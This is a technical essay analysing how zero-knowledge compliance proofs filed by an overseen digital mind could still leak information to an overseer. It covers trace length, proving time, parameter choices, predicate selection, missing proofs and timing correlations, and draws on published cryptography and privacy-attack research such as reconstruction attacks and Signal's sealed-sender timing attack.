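A prover cannot handle a very long trace all at once. In 2023, RISC Zero's prover needed 77 GB of memory for $2^{23}$ rows, and the example mind's longest traces have 131,072 times as many rows. Virtual machines therefore split a trace into segments and prove each one separately. Anoma's *RISC Zero proving system* explains that RISC Zero's segments have equal length, so a longer program needs more segment proofs.

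RISC Zero's *Proof System Overview* describes three ways to deliver a proof. The prover can send one STARK per segment, combine these into a single recursive STARK showing that all the segment proofs are valid, or wrap that recursive proof in a Groth16 proof.

If the example mind sent one STARK per segment, the overseer could count them. With segments of $2^{20}$ steps, an interval would have between 1,024 and 1,048,576 segments, so the count could leak up to 20 bits about the computation's length per interval, or 2,880 bits over a day. The bound is 3.3 bits per interval when the statement gives only the rounded length. Sending the segment proofs would also be impractical, because at 273 kB each, those for the longest interval would take up 286 GB.

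These segment proofs are the basic proofs that RISC Zero warns leak the length of execution. The company says its recursive proofs do not. Starknet's measurements are consistent with this for proof size. In one task, RISC Zero's recursive proof was 223 kB at all eight lengths tested, from about 166,000 to 21 million cycles.

Recursion does not always have this effect. OpenVM, another system in Starknet's comparison, also combines its segment proofs into one. Its proofs for the same task were 1,708 kB for shorter computations and 853 or 817 kB for longer ones, so an overseer could have recognised a long computation by its smaller proof. SP1's combined proofs were the same size at every length, but they grew from 1,316 to 1,477 kB when the program used a special circuit for the hash function Keccak, so their size revealed what kind of operation the program had used. A designer should therefore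 compare proof sizes for different kinds of computation as well as for different lengths.

A Groth16 proof always contains the same small number of values, so its size doesn't depend on the computation. zkmcu's *Benchmarks*, from a small project that checks proofs on cheap microcontrollers, lists 256 bytes both for a proof of squaring a number and for a far more complex proof of membership in an anonymous group. When a Groth16 proof wraps a recursive proof, the size of the Groth16 proof reveals nothing about the execution trace.

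### What proving time adds

In Starknet's test, RISC Zero's proving time rose from 17 to 1,207 seconds while the proof size stayed the same. StarkWare's general rule is that proving time grows roughly as $n \log n$ for a trace of length $n$, which is slightly faster than the trace itself grows.

If the example mind sent each proof as soon as it was ready, the overseer could estimate the trace length from the delay. If the overseer could distinguish lengths that differed by 1%, there would be about 700 such steps between $2^{30}$ and $2^{40}$, which gives a leakage bound of 9.4 bits per interval. A Groth16 proof sent promptly could therefore leak almost three times as much about length as a STARK that revealed only the power of two. This assumes that the mind always used the same hardware, that nothing else delayed the proof, and that fixed overhead did not hide the difference. Fixed overhead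 can hide differences between small jobs. For example, Stwo took between 11 and 14 seconds for traces from about 262,000 to 2.1 million cycles, with no clear trend.

The mind could make the delay less informative by proving all the segments at once on separate machines. Then only combining the proofs would take longer for a longer trace. But the owner of the machines could infer the trace's length from how many the mind rented.

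Apart from the secret values discussed above, proving time can also depend on the kind of work the mind did. According to the documentation for Miden, another virtual machine, two programs with the same number of cycles can differ significantly in proving time because Miden records different operations in different parts of the trace. A loop of pure arithmetic lengthens only one part, while repeated hashing lengthens another.

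The number of cycles is an imperfect measure of how much thinking took place. According to RISC Zero's *Guest Optimization Guide*, an addition takes one cycle, but the first use of a one-kilobyte page of memory in a segment takes 1,130 on average. If a mind ran on such a system, looking through scattered memories could produce a longer trace than thinking hard about a single problem.

### What the statement gives away

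How much a proof reveals about a computation also depends on how the designer turns the computation into a statement. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for proving that a program has a security flaw without revealing the flaw or the input that triggers it, and compares what the public statements of several systems reveal about the secret. Cheesecloth and an older system, TinyRAM, disclose an upper limit on the number of steps. Pantry and Buffet disclose an upper limit on the number of passes through every loop. vRAM discloses every instruction that ran but hides the data.

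Designers accept these disclosures because allowing them saves work. TinyRAM has to allow for every possible instruction at every step, even though most of them go unused. vRAM checks only the instruction that ran, so its statements are much smaller, but a verifier could easily discover where in the program the flaw lies.

For a mind, limits on individual loops could reveal far more than total length. If its program had 100 loops, and the mind rounded each loop's limit to one of 20 powers of two in every interval, the limits could leak at most 432 bits per interval. The real leak would be smaller, because the loops would tend to be busy at the same times. But the limit on a loop that compares a plan with its alternatives could still reveal how often the mind had reconsidered. A full list of instructions would show which parts of the mind ran, in what order and for how long.

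Cheesecloth saves some of the work without disclosing the order of execution. It divides the program into short, branch-free stretches of code and makes the instructions in each stretch public. A secret routing network then connects the stretches in the order the program ran them. The tool sets the number of copies of each stretch by analysing the public program and applying a general limit on loops, so the number does not depend on the secret run. If there are too few copies, the prover can use slower, general-purpose stretches for any part of the program.

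Cuéllar and colleagues argue that the field needs a formal account of what such statements leak. Later work on proofs about logical formulas provides parts of that account for particular protocols.

### The size of a hidden argument

Checking a trace shows only what happened in one run. To show that no possible input could make one of its programs break a rule, a mind would need a more general argument. It could write a logical formula that has a solution only if a violation is possible, and then prove that no solution exists. The formula consists of clauses, each a list of alternatives of which at least one must hold. Each step of the argument combines two clauses into a new one, until a step produces a clause with no alternatives, which is a contradiction. The length of the argument is the number of steps, and its width is the number of alternatives in the longest clause.

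*Towards Practical Zero-Knowledge Proof for PSPACE* (Karthikeyan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents two protocols for formulas that combine "for every" with "there exists", such as the claim that one player can win a game whatever the other does. ZKQRES hides the argument but discloses upper limits on its length, width and the number of alternatives that any one simplification removes. ZKWS proves that the prover knows a winning strategy, and discloses upper limits on the size of the circuit that encodes the strategy and on the length and width of the supporting argument. An overseer could use these limits to estimate how difficult the claim was to prove or how complicated the strategy was.

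Karthikeyan and colleagues suggest ways to hide the true sizes. The prover can lengthen the argument by deriving some clauses more than once, encode clauses as if they were wider, and add unused variables to the strategy. All of these increase the computation needed for the proof. The researchers say nobody knows how hard it is to find the hidden argument given the disclosed limits. But if the prover sets the limits to the worst case that the public formula implies, they don't make the search any easier.

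The same researchers also made the opposite trade, revealing more to gain speed. Their protocol normally treats every clause as if it were as wide as the widest one, which wastes computation because most clauses are narrow. Grouping clauses of similar width roughly halved the running time but disclosed information about how the widths were distributed.

Whether such a disclosure matters depends on who receives it. Shen, Huang and Jin (2026), in *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge*, let a seller prove that a secret chip design does what a public specification requires. The protocol discloses the number of clauses, their maximum width and the total number of alternatives in them, which indicates how many gates the design has. The seller may want buyers to know this, since a design with fewer gates is more attractive, but a mind would have no such reason to reveal how complicated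 it is. Shen and colleagues also make their protocol up to 2.88 times faster by disclosing more, and their analysis shows that the verifier still cannot reconstruct the formula. That may be enough to protect a chip design from copying, but an overseer could learn a lot about a mind without reconstructing it.

### Parameters chosen after looking at the secret

A protocol can leak information through a setting that looks purely technical. In *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining*, Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues (2026) set out to reduce the memory needed to prove that a formula has no solution. Programs that find such proofs usually write several steps as one chain. An earlier protocol, ZKUNSAT, splits every chain into single steps and ran out of memory on 290 of 510 test problems. Checking the chains directly used less memory but revealed the length of every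 chain.

Their solution, k-Chain-ZKUNSAT, gives every chain the same public length $k$. It pads shorter chains and splits longer ones. With $k=16$, it completed 357 of the problems, compared with 220 for ZKUNSAT. If the secret argument has chains of lengths $L_1,\ldots,L_n$, the new argument has

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\lceil \frac{L_i}{k} \right\rceil$$

chains, where the brackets mean rounding up.

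The most efficient $k$ for a given argument is the length of its longest chain. Choosing this value minimizes the prover's memory use but reveals that length to the verifier, so Karthikeyan and colleagues recommend choosing $k$ before looking at the argument.

They also warn against proving the same argument with several values of $k$. Suppose one argument has chains of lengths 1 and 5, and another has two chains of length 3. With $k=1$, both produce six chains, so the verifier cannot tell them apart. With $k=3$, the first produces three chains and the second produces two. The researchers prove that running the protocol with every value of $k$ up to the total number of steps reveals how many chains of each length the argument contains. A mind could make the same mistake if it proved an old interval again with different settings after a software update.

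Even when the prover chooses $k$ in advance, the total number of chains and the maximum clause width still depend on the secret argument. Both numbers are part of the public statement, so zero knowledge does not hide them.

In all these cases, the leak comes from a public parameter whose value depends on the secret. If a parameter can take $M$ values and the mind chooses it afresh for each proof, it can leak up to $\log_2 M$ bits per proof. A parameter that everyone fixes in advance leaks nothing. For example, choosing one of ten length limits for every interval could leak about 175,000 bits a year, compared with 3.3 bits for choosing one limit for the whole year.

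A designer can still choose efficient parameters from information that does not come from the secret. The value $k=16$ did best on a public set of test problems, and a mind could adopt such a value without examining its own argument. Cheesecloth bases its choices on the public program, and the worst-case limits for ZKQRES follow from the public formula. To judge a scheme, a reviewer can list every public parameter, including those inside the proof file, and ask who chose each one, when, and what they had seen by then. The reviewer should also check later changes, because a mind that raised its limit after a demanding month would reveal something about that month.

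### What length alone says about the example mind

If the overseer sees only the power of two, length leaks at most 478 bits a day from the example mind. These bits are mostly about how much the mind computed and when. They would reveal something about content only if the overseer already had a short list of what the mind might have been doing.

Such a list would help an overseer identify only some of RISC Zero's nine example programs from 2023. With the standard inputs, the overseer could recognise the chess program from its $2^{18}$ rows and the program that proves it has found Waldo in a picture from its $2^{23}$. But five others, including a password checker and the word game Wordle, all had $2^{16}$ rows. A mind could do far more than nine things in ten minutes, so each row count would usually fit many of them.

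Trace length is better evidence that the mind did little than that it did a lot. A trace of $2^{31}$ rows can contain at most $2^{31}$ steps, so the overseer can be sure that the mind did little by its own standards. A trace of $2^{40}$ rows may reflect hard thinking, inefficient software or a lot of memory access. Over a few weeks, the overseer could probably work out when the mind rests and when it is busy, but might not be able to tell whether it spent a busy hour grieving or doing accounting.

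## What the choice of predicates and the missing proofs reveal

The choice of predicate can reveal what a mind was thinking about much more directly than trace length does. If a mind proves that it treated a simulated being humanely, the overseer also learns that there was a simulated being.

### Program identifiers and public values

Checking a proof requires specifying the claim it is meant to prove. *Native proof verification*, a proposal for the Ethereum blockchain, shows that SP1's checking function takes three inputs: a 32-byte program identifier, the public values and the proof. RISC Zero has an equivalent identifier. In a compliance scheme, the program would be the code that tests a predicate, so the overseer's files would identify the predicate for every proof.

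The identifier is a hash, so the overseer cannot read the program from it. But if the overseer suspects a particular program, it can compile that program and compare the hashes. This is easy with RISC Zero because its tool always compiles the same source code to the same bytes. A guess could succeed if the program contained details specific to the mind, such as a map of where it stores its memories. A designer should put such details in the witness and give every mind the same program.

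Identifiers can also change when the rule does not. RISC Zero's identifier depends on the exact compiled bytes, so even a library update changes it. If minds chose when to update, the new identifiers would show which ones had updated. *Native proof verification* suggests publishing a stable identifier, keeping the changing one secret, and proving that the two correspond, but leaves open how to do this. It would be simpler for all minds to update on the same day.

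The programmer chooses the public values. In RISC Zero, the program writes its public outputs to a journal, which the overseer receives with the proof. Succinct's documentation explains how to read the equivalent values from an SP1 proof. If the overseer only needed to know that the rule was met, but the program output the number of simulated beings, it would disclose that number in every interval without breaking zero knowledge. A reviewer should therefore read every line of code that writes a public value, and the claims about execution that RISC Zero itself adds.

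### Rules that apply only sometimes

Suppose a rule requires a mind to let any sentient being it simulates end the simulation. If the mind proves this predicate only when it runs such a simulation, each proof would reveal that a simulation took place in those ten minutes. This design is also hard to enforce, because a mind that ran a cruel simulation could file no proof, and its record would look like that of a mind that had run no simulation.

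The solution is to prove a broader statement in every interval. If $A$ means that the mind simulated a sentient being, and $C$ means that the being could end the simulation, the mind proves

$$\text{not } A \ \text{ or } \ C.$$

When the predicate is an either-or statement, a zero-knowledge proof hides which half is true. The overseer sees the same predicate 144 times a day, and a mind can no longer avoid the rule by not sending a proof.

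The program that checks the statement should run for the same number of steps whether or not it finds a simulation, or the trace length could reveal the answer.

For the example mind, which always proves seven predicates and proves three others in 5% of intervals each, the average is $7 + 3 \times 0.05 = 7.15$ proofs per interval. Proving all ten every time takes 1.40 times as much work if each predicate costs the same. If the three triggered predicates cost $k$ times as much as the others, the ratio is

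$$\frac{7+3k}{7+0.15k}.$$

With $k=10$ it is 4.35, and it can never exceed 20.

This extra work removes a leak of at most 3 bits per interval. If the triggers are independent, their entropy is

$$3\left(-0.05\log_2 0.05 - 0.95\log_2 0.95\right) \approx 3(0.216+0.070) \approx 0.86 \text{ bits},$$

or about 124 bits a day. The entropy is lower if the three tend to occur together. Rounded trace length leaks almost four times as many bits, but each trigger names something the mind did. For that reason, and because the conditional design is so easy to evade, always proving all ten is probably worth a 40% increase in work. The case is weaker if the triggered predicates are much more expensive than the others.

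### Questions the overseer chooses

An overseer that could add predicates whenever it liked could learn almost anything about the mind. Each truthful yes-or-no answer can halve the number of possibilities, so 20 well-chosen predicates can distinguish $2^{20}$, or about a million, states of mind. The overseer could number the states and ask for each binary digit of the actual state's number. Every proof could still be perfectly zero-knowledge, because the answers would be part of the statements being proved, which zero-knowledge doesn't hide.

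Ordinary rules reveal much less, because almost every mind passes them. If the overseer expects 99% of minds to pass, a pass conveys only 0.014 bits. A predicate that half of minds would pass conveys one bit whether the mind passes or fails. A reviewer can check whether a law-abiding mind could fail a proposed predicate. If it could, the predicate is about the mind's private life, even if the overseer calls it a rule. A rule that every law-abiding mind passes can still be intrusive. For example, a ban on thinking about emigration would let the overseer confirm that a mind had not thought about it.

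The mind's commitments also let the overseer ask for a new proof about a past interval years later, as long as the mind keeps the trace of that interval. Bamberger and colleagues warn that parties who keep agreeing on new properties to prove must watch what all the checks reveal together. They also suggest that zero-knowledge proofs could allow laws requiring partial disclosures that used to be impractical. A government might then demand, for example, twenty facts from a mind's trace, even if it would never demand the whole trace.

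Restricting the overseer to questions about totals would not solve the problem. In 2003, Dinur and Nissim showed that someone who receives enough approximate totals can work out most of the individual records behind them. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the result for a database of people, each with some known details and one secret bit. For a mind, the records could be $n$ intervals, each with a known date and time, and the secret bit for each interval could be whether the mind thought about a certain person during it. The overseer would ask how many intervals in a chosen set had a secret bit of 1.

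Suppose the overseer asks about every possible set, and every answer is off by less than $\alpha n$. It then picks any list of secret bits that fits all the answers to within that error. Dinur and Nissim proved that this list is wrong in at most $4\alpha n$ places. If it were wrong in more, over $2\alpha n$ of the mistakes would be in the same direction, for example zeros that should be ones. The overseer has asked about the set containing exactly those intervals. The true total for that set would differ from the list's total by more than $2\alpha n$, so they could not both be within $\alpha n$ of the answer. If every answer is off by less than 5% of $n$, the overseer recovers at least 80% of the bits.

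That attack needs $2^n$ questions, too many to ask even for the 144 intervals of a single day. But Dinur and Nissim also found an efficient attack that needs only a number of random questions proportional to $n$, provided the errors are well below $\sqrt{n}$, which is 12 for a day. Such attacks also work in practice. According to Cohen and colleagues, the US Census Bureau carried one out in 2018 and, as a result, adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census.

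Yes-or-no proofs offer less protection than approximate totals, because their answers are exact. An overseer could find any total from 0 to 144 in eight questions by asking whether it is at least 72, then at least 36 or 108, and so on. A mind could add random noise to a total and prove that it had done so correctly, as Bamberger and colleagues describe for official statistics. This would suit research about minds, but an overseer checking for torture would need an exact answer.

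The best protection is to fix the list of predicates in advance. Additions should apply to all minds and only to future intervals, so that the overseer cannot design a predicate around one mind or its past. But a fixed list cannot cover harms that nobody foresaw. Bamberger and colleagues see a similar problem with committing to rules in advance and suggest procedures for revisiting those rules when something unexpected happens.

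A budget of extra questions would be more flexible. If the mind can prove yes, prove no or send nothing, ten questions a year have at most $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ possible outcomes, so they leak at most 15.8 bits. This bound holds even if the overseer chooses each question after seeing the previous answers. It is far below the example mind's bound of 910 bits a day, but the overseer would choose questions whose answers are valuable to it. Agencies that shared their files would also need to share one budget.

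### Missing and refused proofs

An observer can also learn from a missing proof. If the example mind always had to prove all ten predicates, and any of the proofs could fail to arrive, an observer could see any of $2^{10}$ patterns per interval, so the leakage bound would be 10 bits. The bound is zero only if proofs never go missing. If each proof independently failed to arrive once in a thousand times, the entropy would be only 0.11 bits per interval, but the rare failures could be very revealing.

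Suppose technical faults disrupt one interval in 1,000 and the mind breaks a rule in one interval in 100,000. If the overseer knows only that something is missing, the chance that the mind broke a rule is about 1%. But a power cut would probably stop all ten proofs, while a violation might stop only one. If each violation stops one proof, and only one fault in 100 does the same, a single missing proof is as likely to come from a violation as from a fault, and the overseer knows which rule to ask about. Sending all ten proofs or none would hide which one had failed, though the overseer would have to investigate more faults that didn't involve a violation.

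Refusing a question can reveal more than answering it. A mind might use a guard program that refuses any question whose answer would disclose too much. Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* shows how this can fail. A database's guard must prevent anyone from learning any of three secret numbers. A user asks for their sum and learns that it is 15, then asks for the largest, which the guard refuses to give. The answer would have given away a number only if all three were 5, so the refusal reveals all of them.

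The solution is called simulatable auditing, and it uses the same idea as the definition of zero knowledge. The guard decides whether to refuse using only the new question and the earlier questions and answers. The user already knows all of these, so they could have predicted the refusal and learn nothing from it. In the example, the guard would refuse to give the largest number whatever the three numbers were. A mind's guard should likewise decide without looking at the trace. A budget has this property if the mind always refuses the eleventh question.

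### When proving is optional

Making a predicate optional may not protect a mind that prefers to stay silent. *Unraveling Privacy* (Peppet, 2011) illustrates this with sellers of closed crates that hold up to 100 oranges. Sellers may stay silent but face heavy penalties for lying. A seller with 100 oranges will say so to get the full price. Buyers will then assume that a silent seller has at most 99, so the seller with 99 will speak up too. The same reasoning continues down to the seller with a single orange.

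Minds could face the same pressure. Those with the most reassuring computations would volunteer proofs, and the overseer would begin to suspect the rest. Peppet quotes an executive whose company was installing iris scanners in León, Mexico: "Opting out actually puts more of a flag on you".

This unravelling can stop early. Peppet notes that people may stay silent because disclosure is expensive or because they do not know the answer, and that others do not always draw the right conclusion from silence. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, but many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. An overseer might get such feedback from investigations over the years. Cost is a good excuse for silence now, but it will become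 less convincing as proofs get cheaper. Peppet expects most of the known limits on unravelling to do little to protect privacy as the cost of disclosure falls.

Peppet considers three kinds of legal response, called "don't ask", "don't tell" and "don't use" rules. Applied to minds, these could bar the overseer from requesting optional proofs, bar minds from volunteering them, or bar the overseer from acting on them or on their absence. A ban on use would be hard to enforce, because nobody can easily tell why an overseer decided to investigate someone. A ban on volunteering is paternalistic, and a mind with the right software could still make a proof and show it to someone privately.

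The official channel, at least, can reject proofs that are not on the list. Taiko, an Ethereum network described in *Native proof verification*, does this by accepting proofs only from programs it has marked as trusted. An overseer could do the same and require every mind to prove every predicate on its list, so that no official proof would be optional. Taiko still leaves senders a smaller choice, because it requires one proof from a secure enclave and another from either RISC Zero or SP1, and each submission reveals which of the two the sender chose. A compliance scheme should specify which proof system to use.

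### Hiding which predicate ran

Some systems hide the choice of program from the verifier. One is Zexe, a design for private transactions on a public ledger. *VeriZexe* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains that visible programs can reveal which type of asset someone is trading, even when the amount is secret. In Zexe, the user makes an inner proof for each predicate, then an outer proof that the inner ones are valid. The outer proof's witness includes the inner proofs and their verification keys. The ledger's operators check only the outer proof.

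For a transaction with two inputs and two outputs, the original Zexe took 14.3 seconds and 6.56 GB of memory to produce a 0.482 kB proof, and VeriZexe took 16.9 seconds and 6.61 GB to produce a 4.138 kB proof. Checking the proof took 15 milliseconds in Zexe and 18 in VeriZexe. The original Zexe needed a separate trusted setup for each application, while VeriZexe needs only one for all of them. Predicates about a mind would be far larger than those for a payment, but most of the extra work of hiding them is in checking the inner proofs, which are short whatever the size of the computation.

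An overseer would still need to know that the mind had checked the right rule. The outer proof could show that the hidden predicate was on an approved list. RISC Zero does something similar with its recursion programs. Each has its own identifier, and the public input to the final Groth16 proof identifies the whole list of allowed programs.

With this method, the example mind could file eight proofs per interval instead of ten. The eighth would cover whichever of the three occasional predicates had been triggered, or none. That is 1.12 times the conditional design's average, not counting the extra work of hiding. Two or more triggers would coincide in 0.7% of intervals, about once a day, and the mind would have to save the extra proofs for later intervals. The hidden proof would also need to show that the mind had not left out any triggered predicate, so the method saves work only if detecting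 a trigger takes much less work than checking the rule.

A universal circuit can hide an arbitrary predicate, even one that is not on a public list. It can imitate any circuit up to size $n$, and a string of control bits determines which one. Keeping the control bits secret hides the imitated circuit. *Pushing the Limits of Valiant's Universal Circuits*, by Liu, Yu and colleagues, gives a construction with about $3n\log_2 n$ AND gates and $12n\log_2 n$ gates in total. Valiant's original designs needed $5n\log_2 n$ and $4.75n\log_2 n$ AND gates. The size of any universal circuit must grow at least in proportion to $n \log n$.

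For a predicate with $2^{20}$ gates, the formula gives 240 gates for each original gate. Checking every predicate on a public list would take fewer gates unless the list had more than about 240 predicates of that size. Universal circuits are more useful when one party has a secret function and another has a secret input. An overseer could use one to keep a rule secret from the mind it was checking, but then the mind couldn't tell whether the rule was really a question about its private life.

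SP1 and RISC Zero can already run any program, and each version of either system uses one verification key for all programs. The program's identifier is a separate public input. A designer could instead make the identifier part of the witness and prove that it is on the approved list, without needing a universal circuit.

An overseer may still recognise a hidden predicate from everything else it sees. Aztec, an Ethereum network that lets users run private functions without revealing which ones, calls the visible traces of these functions "fingerprints". Aztec's *Privacy Considerations* lists among these traces calls to public functions, public log entries, and the number of messages sent to Ethereum. Aztec pads the counts of some other outputs, but notes that hiding the functions would be pointless if each had a unique fingerprint. It proposes that developers keep to a small set of standard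 fingerprints, for example by making the numbers of certain outputs equal to each other and to a power of two. This should be easier for a compliance scheme than for an open network, because one designer could give all the predicates on the list the same number of public values, the same proof size and the same running time.

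## What the timing and frequency of proofs reveal over a long record

An overseer that keeps its files for ten years will have records of 525,600 intervals of the example mind's life. A leak too small to matter in one interval can become informative over that many, even though the proofs still hide the witness as well as they did on the first day.

### Why repeated proofs still hide the witness

Under the original definition of zero knowledge, a protocol can be safe to run once but unsafe to run twice, because a cheating verifier can use what it saw in the first run to choose its messages in the second. Goldreich and Oren (1994), in *Definitions and Properties of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems*, addressed this problem with a stricter definition, auxiliary-input zero knowledge. It gives the verifier and the simulator the same extra string, which contains anything the verifier already knows,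 such as all the earlier proofs. They proved that protocols meeting this definition remain zero-knowledge when run one after another, and argued that every zero-knowledge proof known at the time met it.

The remaining risk grows at most in proportion to the number of proofs. If a test's chance of outputting 1 differs by at most $\eta$ between a real proof and a simulated one, it differs by at most $k\eta$ for $k$ proofs. At ten proofs per interval, the example mind sends about 5.3 million proofs in ten years. If $\eta$ is $2^{-100}$, the difference over all of them is still below $2^{-77}$.

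This guarantee has two conditions that a reviewer can check. First, the prover must use fresh randomness. Goldreich and Oren showed that without it, auxiliary-input zero knowledge is possible only for statements that the verifier could have checked efficiently alone. The second condition concerns the hash function that replaces the verifier's random choices in most modern systems. Security proofs usually treat it as a random function that everyone can query. In *Zero Knowledge in the Random Oracle Model, Revisited* (2009), Wee showed that earlier definitions for this setting do not guarantee safety under repetition, because old proofs contain information about the function. Wee's stronger definitions do, though Wee notes that all "natural" protocols of this type stay zero-knowledge when repeated anyway.

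If both conditions hold, a thousand proofs reveal no more about the witness than a thousand true statements would. But the statements and their timing can reveal more as they accumulate. Goldreich and Petrank give two examples, one of a leak that repetition does not increase and one of a leak that it does. In the first, Alice sends Bob a number of a kind he cannot reliably produce himself. He would learn nothing new from further numbers of that kind, because he can make them by multiplying the first by random squares. In the second, Alice reveals the last binary digit of a secret square root whenever Bob asks about a number of his choice. Each answer reveals little, but enough of them let Bob factor a large number that he could not have factored alone.

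The overseer learns a mind's declared architecture once, as in the first example, but learns something new from trace lengths and arrival times in every interval, as in the second.

### Averaging many intervals

The simplest way to use a long record is to average it. If something shifts a measurement by $\delta$ standard deviations, the average of $n$ independent measurements will differ from the old average by

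$$z = \delta\sqrt{n}$$

standard errors. A shift of one tenth of a standard deviation is invisible in any single proof, but after 2,500 independent proofs it reaches $0.1 \times 50 = 5$ standard errors, which chance would almost never produce. All of the example mind's proofs for an interval share one trace length, so they count as a single measurement, and 2,500 measurements take 17 days.

For the example mind, the standard deviation of the rounded trace length is 2.87 doublings, so a tenth of it corresponds to traces typically 22% longer. Rounding to a power of two doesn't hide this, because longer traces cross into the next power of two more often. The calculation assumes that the overseer knows the old average exactly. If it has to estimate that average from an earlier period of equal length, it needs 35 days before the change and 35 days after.

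Correlated errors can make averaging much less effective. If every pair of measurements has correlation $\rho$, the standard error of the average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one measurement. With a correlation of only 0.01, the standard error never falls below $\sigma/10$, so a shift of that size never exceeds one standard error, however long the record. Delays could have such a shared error if the mind's hardware ran slightly slow for the whole period.

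Correlations that fade with time only postpone detection. If each interval has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, 0.81 with the one before that, and so on, 2,500 intervals provide about as much information as 130 independent ones. The overseer would then need 11 months instead of 17 days.

### Combining weak tests

An overseer might also look for a particular lasting state, such as a secret project that the mind works on every day. Suppose one mind in 10,000 is in this state, and the overseer's test flags 99% of those minds and 1% of the others. Among a million minds, the test correctly flags 99 and wrongly flags 9,999, so only about 1% of the flags are correct.

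Repeating the test changes this quickly. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the same factor for every independent alarm:

$$\text{odds after } k \text{ alarms} = \frac{1}{9{,}999}\times\left(\frac{0.99}{0.01}\right)^k.$$

| Alarms in a row | Chance that the mind is in the state |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 3 | 99% |

The overseer must also count the tests that raise no alarm, each of which divides the odds by 99. If it tested every interval for a year, an ordinary mind would set off about 526 false alarms, so it would be a mistake to pick out three of them as evidence.

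The 99% figure also assumes that false alarms are independent. Some minds might have a harmless habit that sets off the test every time. If one mind in 1,000 has such a habit, about 1,000 of the million minds will raise three false alarms in a row, compared with 97 minds that are really in the state. Three alarms are then right only about 9% of the time. Repeating the same test will not help, and an overseer that ignored this could become very confident about the wrong minds. The overseer would need a different kind of test that the habit does not affect.

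### Daily rhythms and sudden changes

To find a daily rhythm, the overseer can average the measurements for each of the day's 144 intervals across days. After a year, each average covers 365 measurements, and its standard error corresponds to about 11% in trace length. This is precise enough to show when the mind usually rests, works hard or changes activity.

If the overseer does not know which rhythm to look for, it can test every possible period with a Fourier transform. After a year, a regular wave with an amplitude of a tenth of a standard deviation would produce a peak about 130 times the average noise level, while the highest of the roughly 26,000 noise peaks would typically be only about 10 times that level. The overseer could also tell a 24-hour cycle from one about four minutes longer.

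Studies of messaging apps show how timing can expose such rhythms in people. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Gegenhuber, Günther and colleagues measured how long phones took to send delivery receipts, the automatic signals that a message has arrived. On an iPhone running WhatsApp, receipts took up to a second when the screen was on and longer when it was off. By sending messages that caused no notification, the researchers could probe a phone more than once a second and infer its owner's daily schedule. *Democratizing Measurement of Critical Mobile Infrastructure* (2026) points out that the lack of notifications makes long-term observation possible. An overseer would not need silent messages, because the mind would have to send it proofs all day. The effect may not be the same size for a mind, since it comes from how phones save power.

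To detect a change soon after it happens, the overseer can use a cumulative sum test, a standard method in factory quality control. It expresses each new measurement as $z_t$, the number of standard deviations from the mind's usual average, and updates a running score:

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \delta z_t - \frac{\delta^2}{2}\right).$$

The score stays near zero while nothing changes and climbs after a shift of $\delta$ standard deviations. The overseer raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold $b$. If measurements are independent and roughly normal, false alarms come on average at least $e^b$ intervals apart, and the test takes about $2b/\delta^2$ intervals to detect a real shift. To average at most one false alarm per ten years, the overseer sets $b$ to 13.2. The test would then detect a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation after about 18 days and a full standard deviation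 after about four and a half hours. Daily rhythms can also set off the test, so the overseer should first subtract the usual value for that time of day.

### Matching the record to other events

The overseer may be able to explain a change by comparing the record with something else it knows. For example, it could compare the mind's average activity in the hour after each public speech by a certain politician with its average in ordinary hours. If activity rises by half a standard deviation after the speeches, 20 speeches give 120 intervals and a difference of about 5.5 standard errors. This shows that the mind's activity is related to the speeches, but not what it thinks of them. The overseer would also have to rule out other causes, such as the speeches always taking place at a busy time of day.

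The same method can reveal who communicates with whom, as it did with Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Signal's server must know a message's recipient to deliver it, but a feature called sealed sender hides the sender. Signal's *Technology preview* compares this to removing the "from" address from the outside of a package. Signal also pads messages to multiples of 160 bytes, so a message's length reveals little about its type.

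Martiny, Kaptchuk and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Signal's Sealed Sender*, found that the server could still work out the sender from delivery receipts. When Alice writes to Bob, his phone automatically sends her a receipt, typically within a second and a half. The server sees a message go to Bob and, moments later, messages go to Alice and many unrelated users. One such observation reveals little, but Alice will keep appearing after messages to Bob. The attack works as follows:

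1. Start a count of zero for every user.
2. Take a short period just after a message to Bob, and add one to the count of everyone who receives a message in it.
3. Take a random period of the same length, and subtract one from the count of everyone who receives a message in it.
4. Repeat, then look for the highest counts.

The subtraction stops popular users from looking like Bob's contacts. If $t$ is the chance that Alice receives a message just after Bob does, $r$ is her chance in a random period, and there are $m$ users, then after $n$ periods of each kind she ranks above everyone who is not in contact with Bob with probability at least

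$$1 - m\,e^{-n(t-r)^2/4}.$$

Martiny and colleagues assume that these chances stay fixed and that periods are independent. With a million users and $t-r$ close to 1, the formula guarantees the attacker a 99% chance of success after 74 periods of each kind. Doubling the number of users adds only three periods, so having more users offers little protection, but halving $t-r$ makes the attacker wait four times as long.

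The attack was much faster in simulations than the formula guarantees. Among a million simulated users, the server needed fewer than five messages to identify Alice if only she was writing to Bob. If five others were also writing to him, it took about 60 periods in the worst case, half of them chosen at random. In a simulation with 500,000 users, delaying receipts by up to an hour raised the number of messages needed to only about 60. Martiny and colleagues had no access to Signal's servers, so these numbers indicate the scale of the problem rather than the exact risk to real users.

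They proposed that Alice receive replies at a temporary anonymous mailbox that the server could not link to her long-term identity. They estimated that preventing abuse of 10 million new mailboxes a day would cost Signal about $40 a month. Signal acknowledged the finding, but Gegenhuber and colleagues report that users still cannot turn off delivery receipts and that the services they studied have not adopted random delays. *No safety in numbers* (Brigham and Hopper, 2023) extended the attack to group chats, where a burst of receipts follows every message, but its results are only theoretical. In *Generic Anonymity Wrapper for Messaging Protocols*, Thiemt, Rösler and colleagues (2025) offer a more efficient way to hide the identifiers attached to messages, and say that Signal is considering it. Hiding identifiers would not by itself stop a timing attack.

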